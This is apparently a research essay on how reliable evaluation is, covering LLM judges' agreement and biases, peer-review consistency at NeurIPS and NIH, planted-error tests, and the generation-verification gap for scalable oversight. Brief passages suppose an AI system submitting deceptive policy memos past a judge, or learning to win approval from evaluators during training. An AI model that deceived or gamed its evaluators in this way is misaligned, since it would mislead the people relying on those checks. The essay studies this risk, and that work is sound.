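OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. If chance agreement is roughly 50% in both cases, the grader's agreement was 15.7 points above chance, about three quarters of the experts' 20.8. The researchers recommend human experts and don't treat the grader as a full substitute.

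Unreliable individual verdicts can still give a useful average. GDPval's main results used three outputs from each model on every task and three graders for each output, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Random errors largely cancel over so many comparisons. The survey of story evaluation likewise reports that LLM judges' ratings agree well with people's for ranking story-writing systems, but only moderately or weakly for individual stories. A developer choosing between two systems can therefore use a judge that is too unreliable to mark one student's essay, provided the judge's errors don't consistently favour one system.

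### How well LLM judges agree with people

Reports on LLM judges often give a high percentage of agreement with people. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median of 83% across 13 studies comparing these judges with experts. But in one study, 80% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only 0.59. In another, the judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. Agreeing with at least one expert is an odd standard because it gets easier to meet as the experts disagree more. For example, if two experts give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, either answer from the judge counts as agreement.

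*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where human experts had chosen between chatbot answers or declared a tie, the judge with the highest kappa matched the experts 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. Chance agreement, which the researchers give as the reason for the gap, can't explain all of it. If chance agreement is one third, as they suggest, 84.9% would give a kappa of about 0.77. Much of the gap may come from how the judges handled ties, because the 84.9% leaves out the comparisons that the experts called ties.

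Agreement also depends on the kind of task. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench and 0.88 on JudgeBench, whose labels reflect objective correctness rather than preference. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and next to last on JudgeBench. Good results on questions with right answers are therefore weak evidence that a judge will do well on essays, and vice versa.

A judge can agree closely with humans on one criterion and poorly on another. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three LLM judges checked replies to users with symptoms of psychosis against seven written criteria, such as whether the reply validated a delusion. Their overall kappas against the human consensus were 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75, but those for single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.

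Human judges also have trouble agreeing. In *MATRI* (2026), three medical experts rated an assistant's advice on maternal health. They agreed moderately about its correctness, with a weighted kappa of 0.45, but hardly at all about how well it communicated (0.14). On communication, the LLM judge's weighted kappa with the experts was 0.045. It is hard to call the judge wrong, because the experts' ratings didn't provide a clear standard to compare it with.

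A judge can also appear to match an expert because of how researchers make the comparison. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), three legal experts rated how satisfied the parties were in 50 simulated disputes. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.344. The best LLM judge reached 0.358, but this measured its agreement with the experts' majority vote, which is usually less noisy than a single expert's verdict. To make the comparison fair, the researchers could have tested each expert against a majority that excluded that expert.

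### Order, length and the judge's own style

An LLM judge comparing two answers may favour the one shown first or the one shown second. Norman and colleagues tested this by showing each pair in both orders. The smallest model, Qwen 3 8B, gave almost identical verdicts when they repeated the same comparison, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. It also had the strongest order bias. Its share of verdicts for one position was 19 percentage points from an even split, compared with 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Running Qwen a hundred times would make its verdicts look very dependable without reducing this bias.

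Studies disagree on whether judges favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the judge's preference for it. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, found that length affected verdicts more than order did and that some judges strongly favoured wordy answers. Its test was more direct because it compared each answer with a longer version that had the same meaning. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five judges preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. All five usually chose the longer answer when the extra text made it more complete, as a good judge should, so a correlation between length and scores isn't enough to establish a bias.

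Judges may also favour their own outputs. *MM-JudgeBias* found this tendency, and GDPval's automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed less with experts on work by capable OpenAI models. In *Judging the Judges*, however, judges didn't consistently prefer models from their own family.

In a test of creative writing, an LLM judge showed a broader preference for machine-written text. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, took 100 stories from an online writing forum and had five AI models write another 100. People and the LLM judge rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without knowing who wrote them. For creativity, people gave the human stories an average of 3.16 and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be chance. The LLM judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every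 AI story a 5. It favoured the AI stories on all 11 qualities, while people saw a clear difference on only two.

For the human-written stories, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Tutone and colleagues used only one judge, so the result may not hold for others, and their human and AI stories answered different prompts. Still, a judge that gives every AI story full marks for creativity can't help anyone choose among them, even if its scores are consistent.

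Using several LLM judges doesn't necessarily remove such biases. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four LLM judges decided whether 50 answers handled uncertainty appropriately. All four were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians, by 14 to 32 percentage points, so averaging their verdicts didn't correct the leniency. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Williams and colleagues in which even the best of five LLM judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and pooling the judges improved agreement only a little. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts a larger improvement because it assumes independent errors, but errors can be correlated across groups of studies as well as groups of judges.

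### Three reasons judges disagree

A low kappa may come from noise, a judge's consistent bias, or a real difference in values. Each needs a different response, but kappa doesn't show which is the cause.

Noise is variation in the same judge's verdicts on the same work. A teacher's mark may change because she is tired, or because she has just read a brilliant essay that makes the next one look dull. Having her mark some of the essays again a few weeks later, without seeing her first marks, would measure this noise. The 1961 essay study combined random variation with individual readers' preferences in one figure, and repeated marking would separate them. If noise is the main problem, averaging more verdicts can reduce it, and the Spearman-Brown formula can be used to estimate how many are needed.

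A constant bias shows up as a regular difference between judges' verdicts on the same work. For example, the two clinicians who judged the 50 medical answers had a kappa of only 0.47, but one accepted 70% of the answers and the other 52%. Those figures imply that they disagreed about 13 answers, and that the more lenient clinician accepted 11 of them. Most of their disagreement was therefore about how strict to be. Asking each of them to judge the answers again wouldn't fix this, and averaging their verdicts would only give a standard between theirs.

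To rank the work, a developer can subtract each judge's average from that judge's scores before combining the scores. Deciding what is acceptable requires the judges to discuss borderline examples and agree on a threshold. A developer can handle order bias by showing the LLM judge each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdict changes. Exposing a bias that all the judges share requires outside evidence, such as a fact check or a later result.

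If judges still disagree when each one's verdicts are stable and all are equally strict, the cause may be a difference in values. Suppose ten residents give a score of 9 out of 10 to the memo on charging drivers, and ten others give it a 2. The average is 5.5, about the same as for a memo that everybody thought mediocre. Adding residents would make the average more precise, but it still wouldn't reveal the split.

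It is worth asking the judges for their reasons before treating such a split as a matter of values. One of them may have noticed an invented traffic figure that the others missed, in which case the right response is to correct the others. But if the low scores come from shopkeepers who expect to lose customers and would give the same scores after seeing the best available forecast, the council should see both groups' scores and reasons. A developer who trains an AI system on such verdicts should also keep the two groups' verdicts separate until somebody with the authority has decided how to weigh them.

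## How reliable scientific peer review is

Scientists have long judged one another's work without a test for correctness, and they have studied how well they do it. In peer review, a journal, conference or funding body asks a few experts to read a paper or proposal and recommend a decision. The experts can check some of it, such as the steps of a proof, but they have to judge whether the work is important or promising. Choosing between two research directions, or between two research proposals written by an AI system, takes the same kind of judgement.

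### Two committees for the same paper

Running the whole review process twice is the most direct way to find out how much a decision depends on the reviewers. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, did this in 2014. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence ran as the conference's programme chairs. They picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and divided the reviewers at random into two committees. Each of these papers went through the full process once with each committee. At least three reviewers read it each time, and its authors answered each set of reviews separately. The conference accepted any of these papers that either committee would have accepted.

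By 2021 the conference had 9,122 submissions, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become noisier. That year's programme chairs repeated the experiment on a tenth of the papers, without telling the reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
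| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| **Share with different decisions** | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| **Share expected by chance** | 37.5% | 35.1% |

The 580 include 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without them, the committees differed on 26.6% of the papers in 2021.

The 2021 committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. Two committees that each accepted the same share at random would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of the papers. The real committees disagreed on about a third fewer papers than that, which gives a kappa of about 0.35. This is almost the same as the kappa for the two teachers who picked essays for the school magazine.

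Since both committees rejected most of the papers, a 23% disagreement rate affects a large share of the accepted ones. In 2021, the other committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that one committee had accepted, compared with 49.4% in 2014. So if NeurIPS had run its review again with different people, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. A lottery would have replaced 77% of them. The 2014 figure is uncertain because it rests on so few accepted papers, but the larger 2021 experiment had almost the same result, with no sign that the conference's growth had made decisions more arbitrary.

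Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked the people who had supervised the reviewers why the committees differed, and got answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the respondent considered the paper borderline. In 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they preferred the other committee's. Some disagreements arose because one committee had missed a serious problem that the other found, such as an incorrect proof, which is a mistake rather than a difference in taste. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

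The experiment may overstate the disagreement a little. Some authors wrote a detailed reply only for the copy with the better scores, which could have made the two decisions more likely to differ.

The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. NeurIPS selects its top papers for talks, and in 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers and the other chose 25, with only three in common. That is 8% better than random selection, compared with 35% better for the decision to accept or reject. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that making the conference more selective would make it more arbitrary.

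Cortes and Lawrence tried to work out where the disagreement comes from. They modelled the score that reviewer j gives to paper i as

y_ij = f_i + b_j + e_ij.

Here f_i is the part of the score that all reviewers of the paper share, b_j is how generous the reviewer is in general, and e_ij is that reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Generosity therefore accounts for only about 9% of the variation, and the rest is split almost equally between the shared part and individual opinion. Telling reviewers how strict to be would remove only that 9%. Cortes and Lawrence call e_ij subjective opinion, but it would also include the effects of haste or tiredness, because no reviewer scored the same paper twice.

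Cortes and Lawrence also warn against treating agreement as the goal. They think it may be better for reviewers to make different mistakes than the same ones, because a mistake that every reviewer shared would keep the same kind of paper out every time.

### Agreement about journal papers and grants

Low agreement between reviewers is common outside NeurIPS too. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean reliability of one reviewer's rating was 0.34, and the mean kappa was 0.17. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging three such reviewers would give a reliability of about 0.61. Larger studies and studies that explained their rating system tended to report lower agreement, so Bornmann and colleagues consider reports of high agreement less credible than reports of low agreement.

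Funding bodies judge research that nobody has done yet, which may be harder. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, copied the review procedure of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the medical research in the United States. They had 43 reviewers rate and criticise 25 real applications, and found no agreement about the applications' quality. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score, but reviewers differed from one another, so the same list of faults could lead to a good score from one and a poor score from another.

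This result became well known, and some people cited it as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, object that all 25 applications had won funding, so they were probably all good, and if they hardly differed in quality, the intraclass correlation was bound to be low. They analyzed 2,076 NIH applications and 72 from another agency, across the full range of quality, and estimated reliabilities above 0.6. When they kept only the top applications from these data, estimates of zero became quite likely.

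They also list earlier studies of grant review. In the studies that covered all or most of the applications, reliability ranged from 0.14 to 0.41 for a single reviewer and from 0.25 to 0.68 for the average of two to four reviewers.

The objection seems right. Reviewers can tell good applications from bad ones, and the 25 funded grants were a poor test of that ability. But when money is short, a funding body has to choose among strong applications, so it needs reviewers who can distinguish between those.

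In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists each review three of 48 NIH proposals, so every proposal had about 26 reviewers, far more than the usual three. With three reviewers, the overall score had a reliability of only 0.2, and it would take 12 to reach 0.5. The sample lacked the weakest proposals, since half had won funding at once and the rest were early versions of proposals that won it later.

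NIH reviewers also score several criteria separately. Forscher and colleagues estimate that it would take at least 17 reviewers to score a proposal's significance with a reliability of 0.5. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because they could count publications and past grants. Forscher and colleagues point out that such shortcuts are reliable but not necessarily valid. Cortes and Lawrence suggested that conferences replace their single quality score with separate scores for clarity, rigour, significance and originality. Separate scores would show what reviewers disagree about but, judging by the NIH scores, wouldn't make them agree.

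Discussion makes reviewers on the same panel agree more, but it doesn't make different panels more likely to reach the same conclusion. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a set of slides on the same programme of research, Carnes and Pier (2017) report that agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion. After the panels met, it was 0.67 among members of the same panel but −0.05 between different panels.

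*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a large European grant scheme, is an exception. It found very high agreement between reviewers, even in their independent assessments, and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. This explanation can be compatible with what Erosheva and colleagues say, although it sounds like the opposite. If nearly every proposal deserves a high mark, reviewers' marks will be close together even if the reviewers can't tell which proposal is the best.

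Nobody has found a simple way to pick reviewers who will agree. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to see whether disagreement was related to factors such as the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another. Several factors had a statistically significant relationship with disagreement, but most effects were small.

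### Planting errors

Agreement among reviewers is weak evidence that they notice what is wrong with a paper. An editor can test whether they do by inserting errors into a manuscript and counting how many the reviewers report. This works even though there is no answer key for the paper's overall quality, because the editor knows which errors were inserted.

In a 1998 experiment, researchers put eight errors into one paper. A few reviewers noticed four or five of them, more noticed one or two, and quite a lot noticed none.

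A later and larger experiment used papers on three medical trials. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, describes how the researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each paper and sent the papers to more than 600 reviewers of the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper and about three in the last. They most often noticed biased randomisation, meaning that patients were not assigned to treatments fairly.

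The reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, and fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomisation. Their low numbers can't be excused on the grounds that a reviewer who has found a fatal flaw needn't look for others.

Several reviewers can find more errors than one. If each reviewer had a 2.58/9, or 29%, chance of noticing any given error, independently of the others, three reviewers would together find 9 × (1 − 0.71³), or about 5.8, of the nine errors. The real number would be lower, because some errors are harder to see and reviewers would tend to miss the same ones.

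Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, but there is evidence that reviewers miss natural ones too. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

Training reviewers has helped less than editors hoped. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports a randomised experiment comparing reviewers who attended a workshop, reviewers who received a self-teaching package, and reviewers who had no training. According to a summary by ASAPbio, an organisation concerned with scientific publishing, both trained groups found more major errors than the untrained group. The benefit was no longer apparent six months later, though the trained reviewers were more likely to recommend rejection.

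*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found that training, mentoring and feedback had no effect on the quality of their reports, although the trials gave rather different results. A later review of ten studies by Cochrane, which compiles medical evidence, concluded that training may slightly improve the detection of errors, and that emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably make little or no difference. So giving a judge a list of what to look for isn't enough. These were brief courses and emails, though, so the results don't show what a year of supervised practice would do.

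### What review scores predict

Another way to test reviewers is to compare their scores with how the work later turns out. Seven years after their experiment, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between the reviewers' average score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which could easily be chance. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and for these the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

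Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Part of this contrast may arise because the conference chose the accepted papers largely by their scores. Those scores therefore fall in a narrow range, which makes any correlation smaller. Erosheva and colleagues' objection to the study of 25 funded grants applies here too. But a conference that wants to pick its best papers still has to distinguish among papers within that range.

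Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor of an accepted paper's citations, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers both make reviewers more confident and get more citations. The review form also asked whether a paper might have a major impact, and those answers had a correlation of 0.16 with citations.

Two analyses of much the same grant data reached different conclusions. *Does peer review choose the best science* covers projects that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A score that was worse by one standard deviation was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents, even after adjusting for the investigator's record and institution. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, looked only at the 102,740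 grants with scores in the best 20% and found that the scores poorly distinguished productive projects from unproductive ones.

Both can be right, because a score can be related to results on average, over many thousands of grants, and still be nearly useless for choosing between two good applications. *Registered report protocol*, the plan for the Norwegian study, quotes a literature review that called peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance".

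Citations are a disputed measure of quality. Papers in large fields get more of them, a researcher may cite a paper to criticise it, and acceptance by NeurIPS itself brings a paper more readers. A project that gets no funding will probably produce few publications, but that doesn't show that the reviewers were right to reject it. Erosheva and colleagues also cite critics who say that publication and citation counts don't capture novelty, rigour or potential.

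Replication, or repeating a study to see whether the result holds, comes closer to testing whether the reviewers accepted something true. Large replication projects, most famously in psychology, have failed to reproduce many peer-reviewed findings. Review therefore lets through many unreliable results, but it may still help if the studies it rejects would fail even more often. These projects can't test that, because they repeat only published studies.

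Researchers have also set up prediction markets in which scientists bet on which published findings will replicate, and the prices have helped predict the results. Journals had accepted all of these findings, so the scientists evidently knew something about their reliability that readers couldn't learn from the decision to publish.

Replication also has limits as a measure of quality. A dull result may replicate perfectly, and a replication may fail because the new experiment differed from the old one in an important way. Some work, such as an argument about which problems a field should work on, can't be replicated at all.

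### What can be said for peer review

Defenders of peer review can reply that ranking good papers isn't its main purpose. They say it keeps out clear failures, improves the papers that get through and is only one stage in a longer process.

People often support the claim about failures with the wrong numbers. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund an application 81–82% of the time for poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the time for the top ones. The NeurIPS results look similar. In 2021, when one committee rejected a paper, the other also rejected it 85% of the time, but when one accepted a paper, the other agreed only 49% of the time.

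Much of that difference comes from the high rejection rate. If two committees each rejected 77.3% of papers at random, the second would, on average, agree with 77.3% of the first's rejections but only 22.7% of its acceptances. For both decisions, the real committees' agreement was about 35% of the way from these chance levels to perfect agreement. By this measure, they were no better at recognising bad papers than good ones.

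Reviewers are probably better at separating stronger papers from weaker ones than at finding the very best. The better evidence for this is how agreement at NeurIPS varies with the acceptance rate. Agreement was 35% better than chance at the actual rate and would have been about the same if the conference had accepted a third of the papers. It would have fallen to 25% better than chance if the conference had accepted 16%, and it was only 8% better for the papers chosen for talks. The citation results also support this conclusion, subject to the reservation about narrow ranges.

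There is less evidence that review improves papers. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a recent experiment in which adding a review based on reporting guidelines may have made papers slightly better. Authors often say that reviewers' comments helped them, but they may be biased because they have just spent weeks acting on those comments.

The strongest part of the defence is that a single decision is rarely final. Of the 680 rejected NeurIPS papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced, 427 had appeared elsewhere, many of them at other leading conferences. Researchers can resubmit a good paper after an unlucky rejection, and readers can still find the mistakes in a bad paper that was accepted by luck. Disagreement between reviewers may even be useful if they notice different things. This defence depends on having time to correct mistakes, and Bowkis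 and colleagues warn that there may not be time after somebody deploys a very capable AI system.

### More papers, and AI among the reviewers

Submissions to ICLR, another large machine learning conference, grew from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025, according to Huang's *The Review Lottery* (2026). Nobody has duplicated ICLR's reviews, so Huang tried to estimate from public scores how often two committees would have disagreed. Huang first estimated how much of the variation in scores reflects the papers and how much reflects the reviewers, then simulated two committees for each paper and compared their decisions.

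Huang estimates the disagreement at 20–25% and finds no clear trend over the nine years. When simulated committees have only two reviewers each, disagreement seems to rise by about 0.6 percentage points a year. About two thirds of that rise appears to occur because authors have become more likely to withdraw papers with poor scores, which leaves a larger share of borderline papers among those that get a decision.

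The paper is a new preprint by an independent researcher, and its method somewhat underestimates disagreement. With four reviewers per paper, it gave 21.9% disagreement, while the real NeurIPS committees of 2021 differed on 26.6% of the papers that reached a decision. One likely reason is that the public scores are the final ones, given after reviewers have read one another's comments and moved closer together. The method counts this as agreement about quality.

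Reviewers have also begun to use language models. Huang cites an estimate by Liang and colleagues that models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four conferences in 2023 and 2024. These figures are already old for a practice that changes so quickly. Huang wanted to apply the same method to later years, but it needs a large set of GPT-4-written reviews for comparison, which the project couldn't afford.

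A conference can also use AI to help reviewers without replacing them. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a language model privately suggested improvements to some reviewers, for example when a comment was too vague to help the authors. Some of these reviewers then revised their reviews. Clearer reviews are worth having, but it is harder to establish whether they lead to better decisions, because nobody knows which decisions were right. One way to find out would be to plant errors in some of the papers.

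AI-written reviews could also make experiments like those at NeurIPS harder to interpret. If half the reviewers on both committees submitted reviews written by the same model, the committees would agree more often. The conference would then look less arbitrary, even if the model missed every incorrect proof. Cortes and Lawrence's worry about shared mistakes would apply to every conference whose reviewers used that model.

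### From papers to AI outputs

Some of these findings should also apply to judging AI outputs. To measure how arbitrary a panel's verdicts are, a developer can give a tenth of the work to a second panel that doesn't know about the first. The comparison has to be between panels because the members of one panel will agree after a discussion whether or not they are right. The planted-error test is also easy to copy. A developer can insert a false citation or a faulty step into some essays and research proposals and count how often the judge, human or AI, reports it.

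Reviewers' difficulty in telling strong papers apart matters a good deal for AI. A developer who asks a system for fifty research proposals and keeps the one the judge likes best is in the same position as a NeurIPS committee picking papers for talks. The judge may be able to reject the worst half but choose among the rest little better than at random.

Other findings have more to do with the conditions in which reviewers work. NeurIPS doesn't pay its reviewers, and in one training experiment at a medical journal the average review took about two hours. A developer can pay experts to spend a week on an important proposal, or cheaply run an LLM judge on it many times, so a careful judge might do better than peer reviewers. But agreement is low even among reviewers with plenty of expertise, which suggests that time and money won't remove all of the difficulty.

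Peer reviewers have an easier job than judges of AI outputs in one respect. A scientist writes a few papers a year, wants most of them to be true, and learns slowly and imperfectly what reviewers like. Resubmitting still helps a weak paper. If it has a 15% chance of acceptance at each conference, and the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of four conferences accepts it is 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%. An AI system can produce a hundred versions in an afternoon, and a system in training may produce many thousands and get slightly better at winning approval with each verdict. No experiment on peer review has tested reviewers against authors who do this, so a judge of such a system's outputs would probably have higher error rates than NeurIPS and the medical journals found.

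## Testing whether judging is easier than producing

Peer reviewers miss many errors and struggle to rank good papers, but writing a paper that deserves a NeurIPS talk may be even harder. Plans for scalable oversight depend on whether judging is easier than producing, and low reviewer agreement doesn't show which is easier. To find out, one has to compare how well somebody judges a kind of work with how well they produce it.

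### A program that is easy to write and hard to check

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the claim that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. He thinks people get this idea from problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check, and that these problems support only the much weaker claim that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy.

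His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts. This is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and stops is good enough. But checking whether a program halts is the halting problem, which no procedure can solve for every program.

A commenter replies that the customer doesn't need to be able to check every possible program. Suppose someone submits a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops only if it finds one. The customer can reject it and wait for a program that obviously halts.

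Another commenter's example illustrates this reply. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but someone who sees only the product has no known fast way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. Whoever made the number can supply the factors, though, and the check then takes one multiplication and two quick primality tests. A judge can often make checking easier by requiring evidence with the work.

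The rejoinder is that refusal is less reliable against somebody who is trying to fool the judge. Another objection is that everyday examples make judging look too easy. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. The optimist answered that nobody would be competent to write papers on those terms either. The optimist agreed that checks catch only some fraud, but thought delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching it.

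Whether that is enough depends on how many chances the judge gets. Suppose a judge catches 30% of the policy memos that contain a serious deception, each independently of the others. If a system submits ten such memos, the judge will catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, and the city can then stop using the system. But if a single deceptive memo can do the damage, the judge will still miss it 70% of the time.

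### What the exchange settles for fuzzy work

Wentworth's example shows that judging isn't always easier than producing, but not that judging an essay is hard. His stronger argument is that people choose to delegate work they can check, so their everyday experience is a biased sample of how hard checking is. Another participant points out that many websites don't let visitors enter raw HTML, the code that web pages are made of, because it is hard to confirm that it's harmless. The sites offer a simpler format that can do less. Somebody who looked only at the sites' current checks might conclude that checking is easy, without realizing that the designers had avoided the hard version. But the example also supports the optimist, since avoiding the hard version often works.

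For fuzzy work, "try again" has two weaknesses. First, the judge has to notice that the work can't be checked. A missing proof is easy to see, but an essay that omits the best evidence against its argument looks like any other essay. Second, refusing everything uncheckable excludes good work. The council can send back a memo that gives no source for its traffic forecast, but if it also demands proof that the memo gives shopkeepers the right weight, it will have to reject every memo. A funding body that funded only proposals whose value was obvious from one page would probably get a lot of small, safe projects.

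*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* is generally optimistic about checking, but gives examples where checking takes longer than producing. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. "Eat only bison and broccoli" takes seconds to write, but finding out whether the diet is good for people would take years. The essay also observes that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition maths problem, and with enough test cases, a program can check another program. This helps when somebody can work out the answers beforehand, which nobody can do for a diet that no one has tried.

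The exchange therefore leaves the matter to measurement. We need to know how good particular judges are on particular kinds of work.

### Defining the gap

Motwani and colleagues define a generation-verification gap that researchers can measure. A model writes N drafts in response to a request and picks the one it considers best. The gap is the average quality of its picks minus the average quality of a single draft:

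gap(N) = E[Q(x, y_pick)] − E[Q(x, y)].

Here Q is quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and E means the average over many requests and drafts. If the gap is above zero for some N, the model can use its own judgement to improve on its first attempt.

Suppose a model writes two stories, one of quality 0.7 and one of quality 0.5, and picks the better one 80% of the time. Its picks have an average quality of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66. A single draft averages 0.6, so the gap is 0.06.

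Motwani and colleagues prove that, for two drafts, the gap always equals the average difference in quality between the drafts (0.2 here) multiplied by how much better than chance the judge is at picking the better one (0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 here). When measuring the judge's accuracy, pairs that differ more in quality count for more. The gap is zero if the drafts are all equally good or if the judge can't tell them apart, and negative if the judge tends to prefer the worse draft.

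A positive gap doesn't show that a model is a good critic, since a model that picked the better story only 51% of the time would have one. The definition also covers only a model choosing among its own drafts, so the pick is never better than something the model can already write. Scalable oversight needs a judge that can choose among the drafts of a more capable system, and a judge may be worse at this than at sorting its own work.

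### How much a good choice is worth

We can calculate the value of choosing among any number of drafts if we assume that their quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ, and that the judge's score is quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. We write ρ for the correlation between score and quality, which is the same correlation that a judge's reliability limits.

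If a draft's score is z standard deviations above average, its quality will on average be ρσz above average. The judge picks the highest of N scores. Let m(N) be how many standard deviations above average the highest of N values from a normal distribution is expected to be. The expected gain from choosing is therefore

gain = ρ · σ · m(N).

The table gives the gain in units of σ.

| Drafts | m(N) | Weak judge (ρ = 0.3) | Better judge (ρ = 0.6) | Perfect judge (ρ = 1) |
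|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 3.24 |

Suppose a system's essays on the printing press average 60 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10. The better judge, choosing among 10 essays, picks one worth 69.2 points on average. The weak judge, choosing among 100, picks one worth only 67.5 on average, and would need nearly 600 essays to match the better judge. Doubling ρ doubles the gain over the average essay, while going from 10 essays to 100 increases it by only 63%. Once a developer has a fair number of essays to choose from, improving the judge will usually help more than producing more essays.

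In principle, anybody who can recognise good work can produce it by trying things until something passes, as McCarthy's machine did, but the search may be hopelessly long. Even a perfect judge would struggle to get a masterpiece out of a mediocre writer, since it would take roughly two million drafts to expect one five standard deviations above the writer's average. The length of this search is probably the best reason to think that judging is often easier, because the judge only has to read the work that the producer has to find.

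The formula is less trustworthy for very large N because it assumes that the judge's errors follow a bell curve and that ρ stays the same at the top of the range. A larger pile is also more likely to contain an essay that fools the judge completely.

*Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (2010), by Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, applied similar reasoning to groups of people. The quality of a group's best idea depends on the average quality of its ideas, how much they vary, how many there are, and how well the group can tell which are good. The last three correspond to σ, N and ρ. Girotra and his co-authors compared groups that worked together throughout with groups whose members first worked alone. Those who started alone produced more and better ideas and were better at judging them. The result shows that how people organise their work affects their judgement, but not whether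 judging was easier than having the ideas.

### A test on short stories

Motwani and colleagues measured the gap on fiction with two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. For each prompt, a model wrote N stories, compared every pair itself and kept the story that won most often. Ten stories require 45 comparisons. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, then compared the chosen story with five other stories written for the same prompt.

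If the choice had been random, the chosen stories would have won half of these comparisons. They won more than half even when the model had only two stories to choose from. Their share of wins rose with the number of stories and was higher for the larger model at every N.

For comparison, a perfect judge's pick from N stories would beat a fresh story from the same model with probability N/(N + 1), because the best story is equally likely to be any of the N + 1. That is 67% for two stories and 91% for ten. If a model's pick from two stories won 55% of the time, the model would be choosing the better one about 65% of the time, assuming it was equally likely to choose correctly for every pair. So when N is small, even a good judge's picks win only a little more than half of the comparisons.

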